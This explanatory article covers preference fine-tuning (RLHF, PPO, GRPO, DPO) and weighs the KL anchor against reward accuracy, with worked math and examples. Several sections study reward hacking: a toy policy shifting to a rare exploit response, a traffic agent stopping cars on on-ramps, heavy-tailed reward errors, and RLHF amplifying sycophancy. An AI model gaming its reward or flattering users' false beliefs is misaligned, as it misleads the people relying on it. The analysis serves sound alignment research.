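# How much of preference fine-tuning's success comes from anchoring to the base model rather than from the reward

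## The question and the training methods it concerns

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of training a language model. Developers take a model that already writes fluent text, let it answer prompts, score the answers with a reward, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward only approximates what people want, so developers usually also anchor the model, keeping it close to the version they started from. This stage usually makes models much more useful. It is an open question how much of that improvement comes from the reward being right and how much from the anchoring, which may keep a partly wrong reward from spoiling a model that was already good. Since about 2024, the question has also applied to training models to reason about mathematics and code, which uses nearly the same procedure but with a program that checks answers in place of human judgments.

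### From text predictor to assistant

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Pretraining sets those probabilities by having the model predict an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base produces "George W. Bush", a fact it learned in pretraining, and then runs on into the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organizations and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on that same model, answers in two sentences and stops.

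Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first part of the conversion. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token, using the same loss function as in pretraining. Reward-based training comes next and works on whole responses. The model writes its own answer, a program or a person's preferences determine the answer's score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more or less likely. Nobody has to supply an ideal answer, and the model gets negative as well as positive feedback.

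"Base model" here means the model before the fine-tuning in question. When the reward comes from people's preferences, that model has usually been through SFT, so anchoring keeps the policy close to a model that already behaves like an assistant. Some reasoning runs skip SFT and start from the raw pretrained model, so anchoring preserves that model's behavior instead.

### Policy, reference model and KL divergence

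During reward-based training the model is known as the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The action here is normally a complete response. The policy is a probability distribution: π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy, usually of the starting model. The usual measure of how far the policy has moved from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

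KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The sum runs over all possible responses and is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose a prompt asks whether 91 is prime, and only "yes" and "no" are possible. The reference model answers "no" (correctly, since 91 = 7 × 13) half the time, and training raises that to 90%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the reference model instead answers "no" only 1% of the time and training raises that to 41%, the shift is again forty percentage points, but the divergence is 0.41 × log(0.41/0.01) + 0.59 × log(0.59/0.99), or about 1.22, more than three times as much. KL divergence is large when the policy puts probability where the reference model put almost none, and it does not depend on whether the newly likely answer is right.

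Real prompts have far too many possible responses to sum over. Training code therefore samples responses from the policy and averages the log ratio, a procedure that Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, sets out in a few lines of code. The standard objective then combines reward and distance:

maximize: average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by β. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that training on human preferences and training on checkable answers share this objective and differ only in the source of the reward. The objective's exact optimum is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. Practical algorithms only approximate this optimum.

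### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's choices between responses. Most later work builds on the recipe for InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from its pretrained GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes that recipe. OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 13,000 prompts, using demonstrations from about 40 contractors. For another set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

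Those pairs train a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A one-point gap in score corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a two-point gap to an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

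The resulting reward model is far from exact. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of contractors and tested them on a fifth, the models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time. Some of that error is unavoidable, since the contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Random disagreement is fairly harmless because it averages out, but systematic errors are more worrying. If the reward model overrates long answers, for example, a policy trained hard against it will learn to write long answers. The training reward then keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimization.

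In the last stage, Ouyang and colleagues trained the supervised model against the reward model on 31,000 prompts, using proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model being trained, called the policy, answers a prompt, and the reward model scores the answer. At each token, the training code subtracts a KL penalty measured from the supervised model. The penalty's stated purpose is to limit over-optimization. A separate network, the value function, predicts the score. The advantage, A, is roughly how much the outcome beat that prediction. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one.

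PPO also has a brake of its own, called clipping. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximizes

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip forces ρ into the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Take ε = 0.2 and a token that had probability 0.10 when the policy wrote it. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops growing once the probability passes 0.12, so there is nothing to gain from pushing it higher. If its advantage is negative, the gain stops at 0.08. The comparison is with the policy that wrote the latest batch, however, and that policy moves along as training proceeds. Ten batches in a row at the upper limit would take the token from 0.10 to 0.62. Clipping slows the journey and sets no bound on its length.

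### Checkable answers, GRPO and DPO

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. The program checks a final answer against the known one, or runs tests on code, and typically returns 1 or 0. The name comes from the Tülu 3 project of 2024, and DeepSeek made the method famous with its reasoning model R1.

Most open work on RLVR uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a descendant of it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper PPO without a value function. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, and each response's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

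Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token of a correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and every token of a wrong one gets −0.58. A lone correct answer among eight would get +2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the prompt contributes nothing. The rest of GRPO is PPO's clipped objective with a KL penalty placed directly in the loss rather than in the reward.

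In the original experiment, the rewards came from a reward model trained on correctness judgments. DeepSeek's researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT, sampled 64 answers to each question and set β to 0.04. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the version for RLVR, in which a checker assigns rewards of 0 or 1 and β can be zero. Many groups set β to zero. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), for instance, omits the KL term "for simplicity and memory saving". Lambert gives the more substantive reasons that a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model and that longer training runs benefit from freedom to explore.

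Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but needs no separate reward model and, in its basic form, no sampling during training. It uses β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] as the reward of response y in the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy directly to a fixed set of preference pairs. The loss falls when the policy increases the preferred response's probability, relative to the reference model, by a larger factor than the rejected response's. The reference model is therefore part of DPO's loss, but the policy learns from responses it may never have generated.

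### Two explanations of why it works

One explanation is that the policy learns its good behaviour from the reward, which carries information about what people prefer, or about which answers are correct, that the starting model lacked or failed to use. A more accurate reward should then give a better model, and keeping the policy close to the starting model is a precaution that slows progress somewhat. Lambert leans towards this view for heavy training. He rejects the view that post-training (everything after pretraining) merely teaches a style, and points out that pretrained models can learn through RL to write long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of tests. He also expects the balance to shift further this way as training grows. Only about 5% of DeepSeek R1's compute went to post-training, and by 2026 a single experiment on how RL scales could take as many as 100,000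 GPU hours.

The rival explanation is that the starting model could already do most of what people admire in the finished one. Training makes it do so more dependably, and anchoring to the starting model keeps the reward's mistakes from ruining it. *DeepSeekMath* provides early evidence from a comparison of K sampled answers per question before and after RL. RL raised the share of questions on which the most common answer was right, but not the share on which at least one of the K answers was right. The paper concludes that RL promoted correct answers the model could already produce and did not add to its "fundamental capabilities". Prompting experiments point in the same direction. Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, but adding well-chosen examples before GPT-3's prompt, which changes no weights, cut that to 71%.

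Even if the model already had the ability, as this second explanation holds, it may still have needed an accurate reward to bring it out. Training that only made each question's most common answer more common would raise the score of a single answer, but it would barely change the result of a majority vote over many samples. Since the vote did improve in DeepSeekMath, training probably made the right answer the most common one on some questions where a wrong answer had been, and that required a reward that contained information. The finding also concerns only one small model trained on questions from its own SFT data, and the researchers suspected that the narrow choice of questions and plain sampling had limited what RL could add. Lambert, too, applies the idea that training only draws out existing abilities just to light training recipes.

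### Not breaking the model, and improving it

Much of the disagreement comes from using "success" to mean two things. Training can succeed by not breaking the model, so that its text stays fluent and it keeps its knowledge and its skills outside the training prompts. It can also succeed by improving the model on the task at hand. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) gives the KL penalty two purposes, preserving what the reference model knows and limiting the exploitation of reward errors. Both are forms of protection, and a policy held so close to the reference model that it never changed would succeed in the first sense but not the second.

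InstructGPT's results help separate the effect of the reward from that of anchoring. At 175 billion parameters, the finished model won 73% of comparisons against the supervised model that served as both the starting point for RL and the reference for the KL penalty. A policy that had not moved from that starting point would have won half. Anchoring alone cannot explain the margin. Something had to push the policy in a good direction, and the reward is the obvious candidate, though this result does not show how accurate it had to be. Despite the KL penalty, the models trained with PPO got worse than GPT-3 at several standard tasks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced those losses by mixing in updates on pretraining text, but this hardly changed the raters' preferences.

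### What can act as an anchor

An anchor is anything that keeps the policy close to its starting model. The KL penalty, weighted by the coefficient β, is an explicit anchor. Implicit anchors come from the training procedure and remain when β is zero.

- The KL penalty charges the policy for its distance from a fixed reference model. Its strength is a number that experimenters can turn up, down or off.
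- Clipping limits what one update can gain by changing a token's probability. It has work to do only when the algorithm takes several steps on the same batch, because at the first step ρ equals 1. The DeepSeekMath run took a single step per batch, so its clipping should have been almost idle.
- On-policy sampling means that the policy trains on responses it has just written. A response that the starting model would produce once in a million tries will hardly ever turn up to earn a reward, so training mostly reshuffles what is already fairly likely.
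- Short training, or training with a small learning rate, leaves the weights little time to move. The RLVR stage of Tülu 3 used only about 10,000 prompts.
- Low-rank updates, of which LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the common form, train small added matrices in place of all the model's weights. That restricts the directions in which the model can change, although a restricted change can still be a large one.

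The starting model's own ability does not belong on this list. If a model solves 80% of a set of problems both before and after training, an anchor may explain why the figure did not fall, but pretraining and SFT explain why it started at 80%. An anchor would hold a poor model in place just as firmly. People who argue that "the base model does the work" often confuse these two effects and credit anchoring with ability the model already had.

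### Three ways to tell them apart

The most direct test is to change the reward and keep the anchor fixed. Researchers can swap an accurate reward model for a crude one, or flip some of the labels, and see how much quality drops. If it drops little, the reward's accuracy mattered little over that range. Keeping the anchor fixed takes more than using the same β, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the standard objective as halving β. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes this scale problem, but two rewards can still lead the policy to very different distances from the reference model. A careful comparison therefore reports both β and the KL divergence each run reached.

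The reverse experiment keeps the reward and changes the anchor, most simply by varying β down to zero. If quality collapses without the penalty, the penalty was keeping the model from over-optimizing the reward. If quality doesn't change, the reward may have been good enough to optimize without a penalty, or one of the implicit anchors may have kept the model close to the base model. This experiment alone cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

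The remaining test changes the starting model and keeps the reward, algorithm and anchor the same. It is the only one of the three that measures what the starting model contributes. The benefit is clearest when the reward is random. Some models have improved at mathematics after training on random rewards and others have not, and the reward cannot explain the difference because it carries no information about correctness.

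## What a KL penalty can and cannot do alone

When the standard objective is optimized perfectly, its KL penalty does not improve quality on its own. The penalty limits how far quality can rise or fall, and the reward determines which it does.

### The exact optimum

Take a single prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation, and let r(y) be the training reward of response y. In symbols, the optimum from the previous section is

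π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Z does the rescaling. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(y) = β · log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · log Z

Now average this over the responses of any policy π and subtract β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

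The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so π* is the unique best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula through statistical physics and control theory and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. DPO can take its reward from the rearranged line above because log Z cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

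The easiest way to read the result is to compare two responses, a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

Only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt matter, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. Two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, which is one reason for Lambert's remark that effective RLHF needs a strong starting point. Because the reward is in an exponent, small differences can have large effects. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

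The derivation lets the policy be any distribution, but a real policy is a neural network with limited flexibility and limited training time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) say in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that PPO approximates π* when the network is flexible enough and training runs close to convergence. A short run may stop well before convergence.

### Rewards that carry no information

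If every response earns zero, every exponential equals one and π* is the reference model. The same holds for any constant reward.

It also holds for a random reward, provided the reward is independent of the response. If the training code scores each answer by flipping a fair coin, and gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, then every response has an expected reward of 0.5, and so does every policy. Policies then differ only in their KL penalty, which is smallest for the starting model. Perfect optimization therefore returns exactly that model for any β above zero.

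A random reward leaves the optimum at the base model only if the coin is flipped afresh each time a response is scored. If the code instead flips once for each possible response and stores the result, the reward is fixed but arbitrary, and the optimum shifts probability toward the responses that got heads. Even with fresh flips, the optimum is defined by expected reward, which averages over unlimited samples. A real training run uses a particular series of flips and a particular algorithm, so it can change the model even when the optimum has not moved. When a model gets better at mathematics after training on random rewards, the explanation has to lie in this difference between the training procedure and the objective.

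### What determines the direction

The true quality of a response y is v(y), and t is 1/β. At t = 0 the penalty is infinitely strong and the policy is the reference model. Raising t weakens the penalty and moves the optimum along a path of policies π_t. These are often called tilted policies because they tilt the reference model toward higher rewards.

Along that path, the logarithm of a response's probability is log π_ref(y) + t · r(y) − log Z. Its rate of change in t is r(y) minus the current average reward, so a response gains probability exactly when it scores above the current average. Multiplying each response's change in probability by its quality and adding up gives the rate at which average quality changes:

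d/dt (average v) = average of v · r − (average v) · (average r) = Cov(v, r)

The covariance is taken under π_t, the policy at that point on the path. Slightly weakening the penalty raises quality if, among the responses the current policy produces, better ones tend to score higher, and lowers it if they tend to score lower. β affects the right-hand side only through the policy.

Shapira and colleagues prove this identity to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They let v be agreement with the false belief, so a positive covariance means more sycophancy. If the reference model's answers that agree with the user earn higher rewards on average than those that correct the user, weak optimization makes the model more sycophantic. Such reward gaps were common in their experiments and predicted the direction in which behavior drifted. Their remedy subtracts just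 enough reward from agreeing answers to stop sycophancy from rising, whereas a larger β would only have made it rise less.

Replacing v with r turns the covariance into a variance, which cannot be negative. The average training reward therefore rises along the whole path whether or not quality improves, so a rising reward curve is not evidence that the model is getting better.

The covariance also has to be computed separately for each prompt and then averaged. A reward model could score answers to easy prompts high and answers to hard prompts low. Its scores would correlate with quality across a whole test set, but they would give the policy no useful training signal, because the policy cannot choose its prompts.

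Most important for the dispute over anchoring, the covariance between reward and true quality can change sign as the policy moves away from the reference model. A reward may be accurate on the responses that the reference model usually writes and badly wrong on rare ones, which become common as the penalty weakens. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking (earning a high reward without performing well) by this pattern, in which the reward correlates with true quality under the base policy and optimization breaks the correlation. In its traffic simulation, the trained policy made cars stop indefinitely on highway on-ramps. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the reward's error on such behavior had made little difference under the base policy.

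### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The first is good and has probability 0.4 in the reference model. The second is bad and has probability 0.5999. The third is bad, has probability 0.0001, and exploits a flaw in the reward model. The true values are 1, 0 and 0, and the training rewards are 1, 0 and 5. The results below come from applying the formula for π* to these rewards and to another case in which the reward favors only the second response.

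| Training rewards | β | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average training reward | True quality | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (reference model) | – | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.0001 | – | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 5 | 1 | 0.639 | 0.352 | 0.009 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| 1, 0, 5 | 0.68 | 0.697 | 0.240 | 0.063 | 1.01 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 1, 0, 5 | 0.5 | 0.513 | 0.104 | 0.383 | 2.43 | 0.51 | 3.10 |
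| 1, 0, 5 | 0.25 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 5.00 | under 0.001 | 9.20 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.197 | 0.803 | under 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

As β decreases, quality under the flawed reward rises from 0.40 to a peak of about 0.70 near β = 0.68, then falls because of over-optimization. By β = 0.25, the third response has nearly all the probability and quality is almost zero, although the training reward has risen at every step.

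Checking the reward on samples from the reference model before training would not have revealed the problem. On those samples, the training reward and the true value have a correlation of 0.995, because the response on which they disagree appears once in ten thousand samples.

With a fairly strong penalty (β = 1), a perfect reward of 1, 0 and 0 would give a quality of 0.644, against 0.639 for the flawed one. With a weak penalty (β = 0.25), it would raise quality from almost nothing to 0.973. The reward's accuracy still matters at β = 1, although the comparison between the perfect and flawed rewards might suggest that it hardly does. Deleting the reward at that setting brings quality back to 0.40, and rewarding the second response brings it down to 0.20. The flawed reward did little harm at β = 1 because its error concerned a response the reference model almost never gives. The penalty offers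 no such protection when the reward is wrong about common responses. The policy in the last row of the table stays closer to the reference model than the one that reached 0.64, yet its quality is lower than with no training.

The point at which a KL penalty becomes too weak depends on the size of the reward gaps. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three outputs, whose rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The highest reward again goes to a rare, poor output, but it leads the best output by only 0.02. If the poor output were a hundred times rarer than the best one in the reference model, it would become the more likely of the two only once β fell below about 0.004. In the example above, where the lead is 4 and the odds are 4,000 to one, the exploit becomes more likely than the good response once β falls below about 0.48.

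*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four patterns in how quality changes as optimization strengthens: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and immediate decline. According to their theorem, which is meant to cover tilted policies of this kind, the curve turns at most once. That looks too strong. If the example includes a fourth response with a reference probability of one in a trillion, a training reward of 7 and a true value of 1, quality rises, collapses, and then recovers once β drops below about 0.11, turning twice. The recovery is not a practical reason to train with so low a β, but it does show that a single peak in a plot of quality against β is a result for one particular reward and is not guaranteed for others.

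### How far quality can move

However the reward is wrong, a policy close to the reference model cannot be very different from it in quality. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, makes this precise. For any set of responses, the probabilities that two models give to that set differ by at most √(KL/2). If true quality lies between a lowest and a highest possible value, it follows that

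|average v under π − average v under π_ref| ≤ (highest − lowest) · √(KL/2)

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives a bound of this kind and extends it to rewards without a fixed range, provided that extreme rewards are about as rare under the reference model as in a normal distribution. The bound applies to every policy, regardless of how it was trained, and limits both losses and gains. At a divergence of 0.02, quality on a scale from 0 to 1 can fall or rise by at most 0.1. Mroueh stresses that no better algorithm can exceed the limit on gains.

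In the three-response example, the bound is fairly tight. The policy with the flawed reward at β = 1 has a divergence of 0.15, which limits the change to 0.27, and the actual gain is 0.24. The policy that learned to prefer the second response has a divergence of 0.09, which limits the change to 0.22, and the actual loss is 0.20.

However, the bound no longer constrains quality once the divergence reaches 2, where √(KL/2) equals 1 and quality could fall anywhere on its scale. The divergence is measured over whole responses, so it is the sum of the divergences at each token. A 500-token answer that drifts by only 0.01 per token has a total divergence of 5. For long answers, a policy can therefore look very close to its reference model token by token even when the bound places no limit on its quality.

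For small departures from the reference model there is a sharper result, which separates the two contributions. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the approximation that the divergence of a slightly tilted policy is half of t² times the variance of the reward. The covariance identity says that quality changes by about t times the covariance of v and r. Eliminating t gives

change in quality ≈ (correlation of r and v) · (standard deviation of v) · √(2 · KL)

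with the correlation and standard deviation measured under the reference model, for one prompt. The last factor is the distance the penalty allows. The middle one measures how much the reference model's own answers vary in quality, so a model whose answers are all equally good or all equally bad has nothing to gain. The first factor is reward fidelity, and it runs from −1 to 1. Cutting the correlation from 0.8 to 0.4 halves the gain at a given distance, a correlation of zero removes it, and a negative one turns it into a loss of the same size. Near the starting point, at least, the answer to how much comes from anchoring and how much from the reward is that they multiply. *Murphys Laws* makes the same point about harm: weakening the tilt slows the drift toward bad outputs but cannot guarantee that the drift goes the other way.

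Far from the starting point, the shape of the reward's error distribution matters more than the average size of the errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the training reward as true quality plus an error, and studies heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. With such errors, a policy can give a total probability of c/s to responses whose reward exceeds some high threshold s, which contributes at least c to the average reward. As s grows, the shift in probability shrinks toward zero, and so does the KL divergence. The policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high training reward with almost no KL penalty and no more true quality than the base model. The square-root bound also keeps its true quality from falling much below the base model's.

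The result reverses if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that under these conditions, if true quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without bound as β approaches zero, so a weaker penalty is better.

To see which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of random and model-written texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also ran an automated search for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. These models are small by current standards, and a search that fails to find an exploit doesn't prove that none exists. Independence is the more doubtful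 of the two assumptions, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, because a reward model's errors probably depend on what kind of answer it is scoring. They conclude that the KL term in the objective cannot by itself explain why RLHF works with imperfect rewards.

### The penalty as a Bayesian prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the reference model is the starting point and the reward modifies it, which reverses the description so far of the penalty as a restraint on reward maximization. Bayesian inference multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how well the hypothesis fits the evidence, then rescales. The formula for π* does the same, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the weight of evidence for each response, and π* as the posterior.

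Suppose a chatbot must never curse. Let the evidence be 0 for responses that contain a curse and 1 for all others. If a fifth of the reference model's responses contain a curse, the posterior gives those responses zero probability and multiplies the probability of every other response by 1.25, so the chatbot stops cursing and the relative probabilities of its other responses stay the same.

Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes reward gives the highest-reward response every time, or chooses only among the top responses if several tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite signs of it (repetition, loss of fluency and variety) in earlier work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code. They stress that this problem is separate from wrong rewards, because a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would lead to the same collapse. They hold that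 nobody would want a language model that produces only its best text.

From this they make what they call a double dissociation argument. RL without the KL term degenerates, while generative distributional control, which fits a model to a target distribution without using the RL objective, gets results comparable to those of RL with a penalty. They conclude that the standard method succeeds because it minimizes a divergence, not because it maximizes a reward.

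The KL penalty measures distance from the reference model, but the divergence that Korbak and colleagues credit measures distance from π*, which contains the reward. Their argument therefore doesn't show that anchoring matters more than the reward. A policy that minimized only its distance from the reference model would never change. Generative distributional control also aims at a target that encodes what people want from the model, so the argument compares two ways of using the same information about preferences. It shows that a good prior is necessary, but not how accurate the evidence must be. In the three-response example, the evidence for the exploit outweighs the evidence for the bad but common second response by a factor of 148 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.25. With the larger factor, Bayesian updating easily overrides a prior of one in ten thousand, even though the evidence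 is false.

Other researchers have disputed that collapse is bad in itself. For many purposes, people want the best available answer rather than a random choice among worse ones. Where variety is useful, such as when a user asks for ten different ideas, the reward can encourage it by giving a high score to a tenth idea that works when the first nine did not. On this view, staying close to the distribution of web text substitutes for a better reward that nobody has yet written down. The counterargument is that for some tasks nobody may ever manage to write one. If people cannot reliably judge whether a complicated answer is true, staying near text that people wrote protects against their mistaken judgments.

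Later work supports the first side of this exchange in finding that a KL penalty does not reliably produce variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that with a small β the optimum π* is usually concentrated on one kind of answer. This follows from the formula for the odds of two responses. When β is small, small reward gaps produce enormous odds ratios. Correct answers that earn the same reward keep the odds the reference model gave them at any β, so if the reference model writes one correct solution a thousand times as often as another, the optimum does too. GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, and they report more variety with no loss of quality. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly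 traces collapse to maximizing average reward, which a KL penalty only counteracts. Its method divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which prevents collapse without a penalty. Both remedies build variety into the reward, as the critics had proposed.

Another objection is that the KL penalty may matter mainly because it slows the policy down. A policy that changes gradually keeps exploring, and developers have time to update the reward model before the policy reaches responses that the old one misjudges. If this is the penalty's main benefit, other ways of slowing the policy should work as well, and a carefully tuned PPO run might drop the KL term and rely on clipping. On the Bayesian account, a long run without the penalty would still collapse, because the policy has no posterior to converge to and slower steps only delay the collapse. The two accounts predict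 much the same thing for a short run, so a brief experiment in which removing the penalty does no harm cannot decide between them.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account takes the reward as given, offers little help in choosing β, and doesn't explain why the average reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The small-tilt approximation partly explains this square-root relationship. Setting v equal to r makes the correlation 1, and the gain in training reward becomes the reward's standard deviation times √(2 · KL). Any reward with some variation, accurate or not, produces that curve near the reference model.

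## Offline reinforcement learning that succeeds with wrong rewards

When the reward carries no information, the exact optimum of the standard RLHF objective is the reference model, so the KL penalty preserves the model's quality but doesn't improve it. In offline reinforcement learning, agents trained under a comparable restriction have sometimes learned policies much better than the ones that produced the data, even when the rewards were zero, random or reversed. A theorem gives conditions under which this happens. The evidence comes mostly from simulated robots, and whether a KL penalty does the same for language models is a separate question.

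### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) learns a policy from records of past decisions, without trying out new ones during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) mentions clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as uses. Accurate simulators of patients or students are hard to build, and letting an untrained algorithm experiment on real people could harm them.

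Most of these tasks have many steps. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. An episode is one run through the task, and its return is the total reward collected. The dataset contains steps recorded while one or more earlier policies were acting.

The difficulty already appears in a bandit, a task with one state and a single choice among actions called arms. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the records contain three arms:

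| Arm | Times tried | Average reward | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| B | 50 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| C | 2 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

A greedy learner picks C because it has the highest average, even though that average comes from only two tries. An offline learner cannot try C again to find out whether those tries were lucky, as an online learner would. More arms make the problem worse. If the data also contained 1,000 bad arms, each tried once with a 10% chance of a reward of 1, about 100 of them would have an average of 1.

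### Pessimism and coverage

Pessimism means judging each option by a low estimate of its value. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces the idea with the bandit, then extends it to longer tasks. The last column of the table uses Hoeffding's inequality. After n tries, the true mean lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the observed average with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, that margin is 0.04 after 1,000 tries, 0.19 after 50 and 0.96 after two. The lower-confidence-bound rule subtracts the margin from each option's average and picks the option with the highest result, which is A.

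Jiang and Xie prove the rule's guarantee in a few lines. Let R(a) be an arm's true mean, R⁻(a) its lower bound, a* the best arm and â the chosen one. If the bounds hold, then R(â) ≥ R⁻(â) ≥ R⁻(a*), and therefore

R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(a*)

The rule loses at most the amount by which it underestimates the best arm. If A is the best arm here, the loss is at most about 0.09, no matter how uncertain B and C are. The same argument works with any other arm in place of a*, so the rule also does at least nearly as well as any good arm that the data cover well, even if that arm isn't the best.

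The greedy learner's guarantee needs all-policy coverage, meaning enough data on everything that any candidate policy might do. Pessimism needs only single-policy coverage, enough data on what one good policy does. The usual measure for a policy π is

C(π) = the largest value of d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

where d_π(s, a) is how often π takes action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is how often that pair occurs in the data. An arm that makes up a tenth of the data has C = 10. With n samples, typical error bounds grow with √(C/n). All-policy coverage puts the largest C of any candidate policy into that formula. In a task with two choices at each of 20 steps, where every sequence of choices leads somewhere different, there are more than a million sequences. Some sequence must then make up less than a millionth of the data, so the largest C exceeds a million. Single-policy coverage needs only the C of the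 policy one hopes to match.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) ranks datasets by C*, the optimal policy's coefficient. At C* = 1 the data come from an optimal policy, and larger values mean that more of the data show something else. The paper also shows that the pessimistic lower-confidence-bound rule is not always the best choice. When the best arm accounts for more than half of the data, picking the most-played arm has an expected loss that shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, while the bound for the pessimistic rule shrinks only as the inverse square root. If each sample has a 70% chance of coming from the best arm, the chance that it is not the most-played arm after 100 samples is below 0.02%. Picking the most-played arm doesn't use the rewards, so they are unnecessary when the data are this good.

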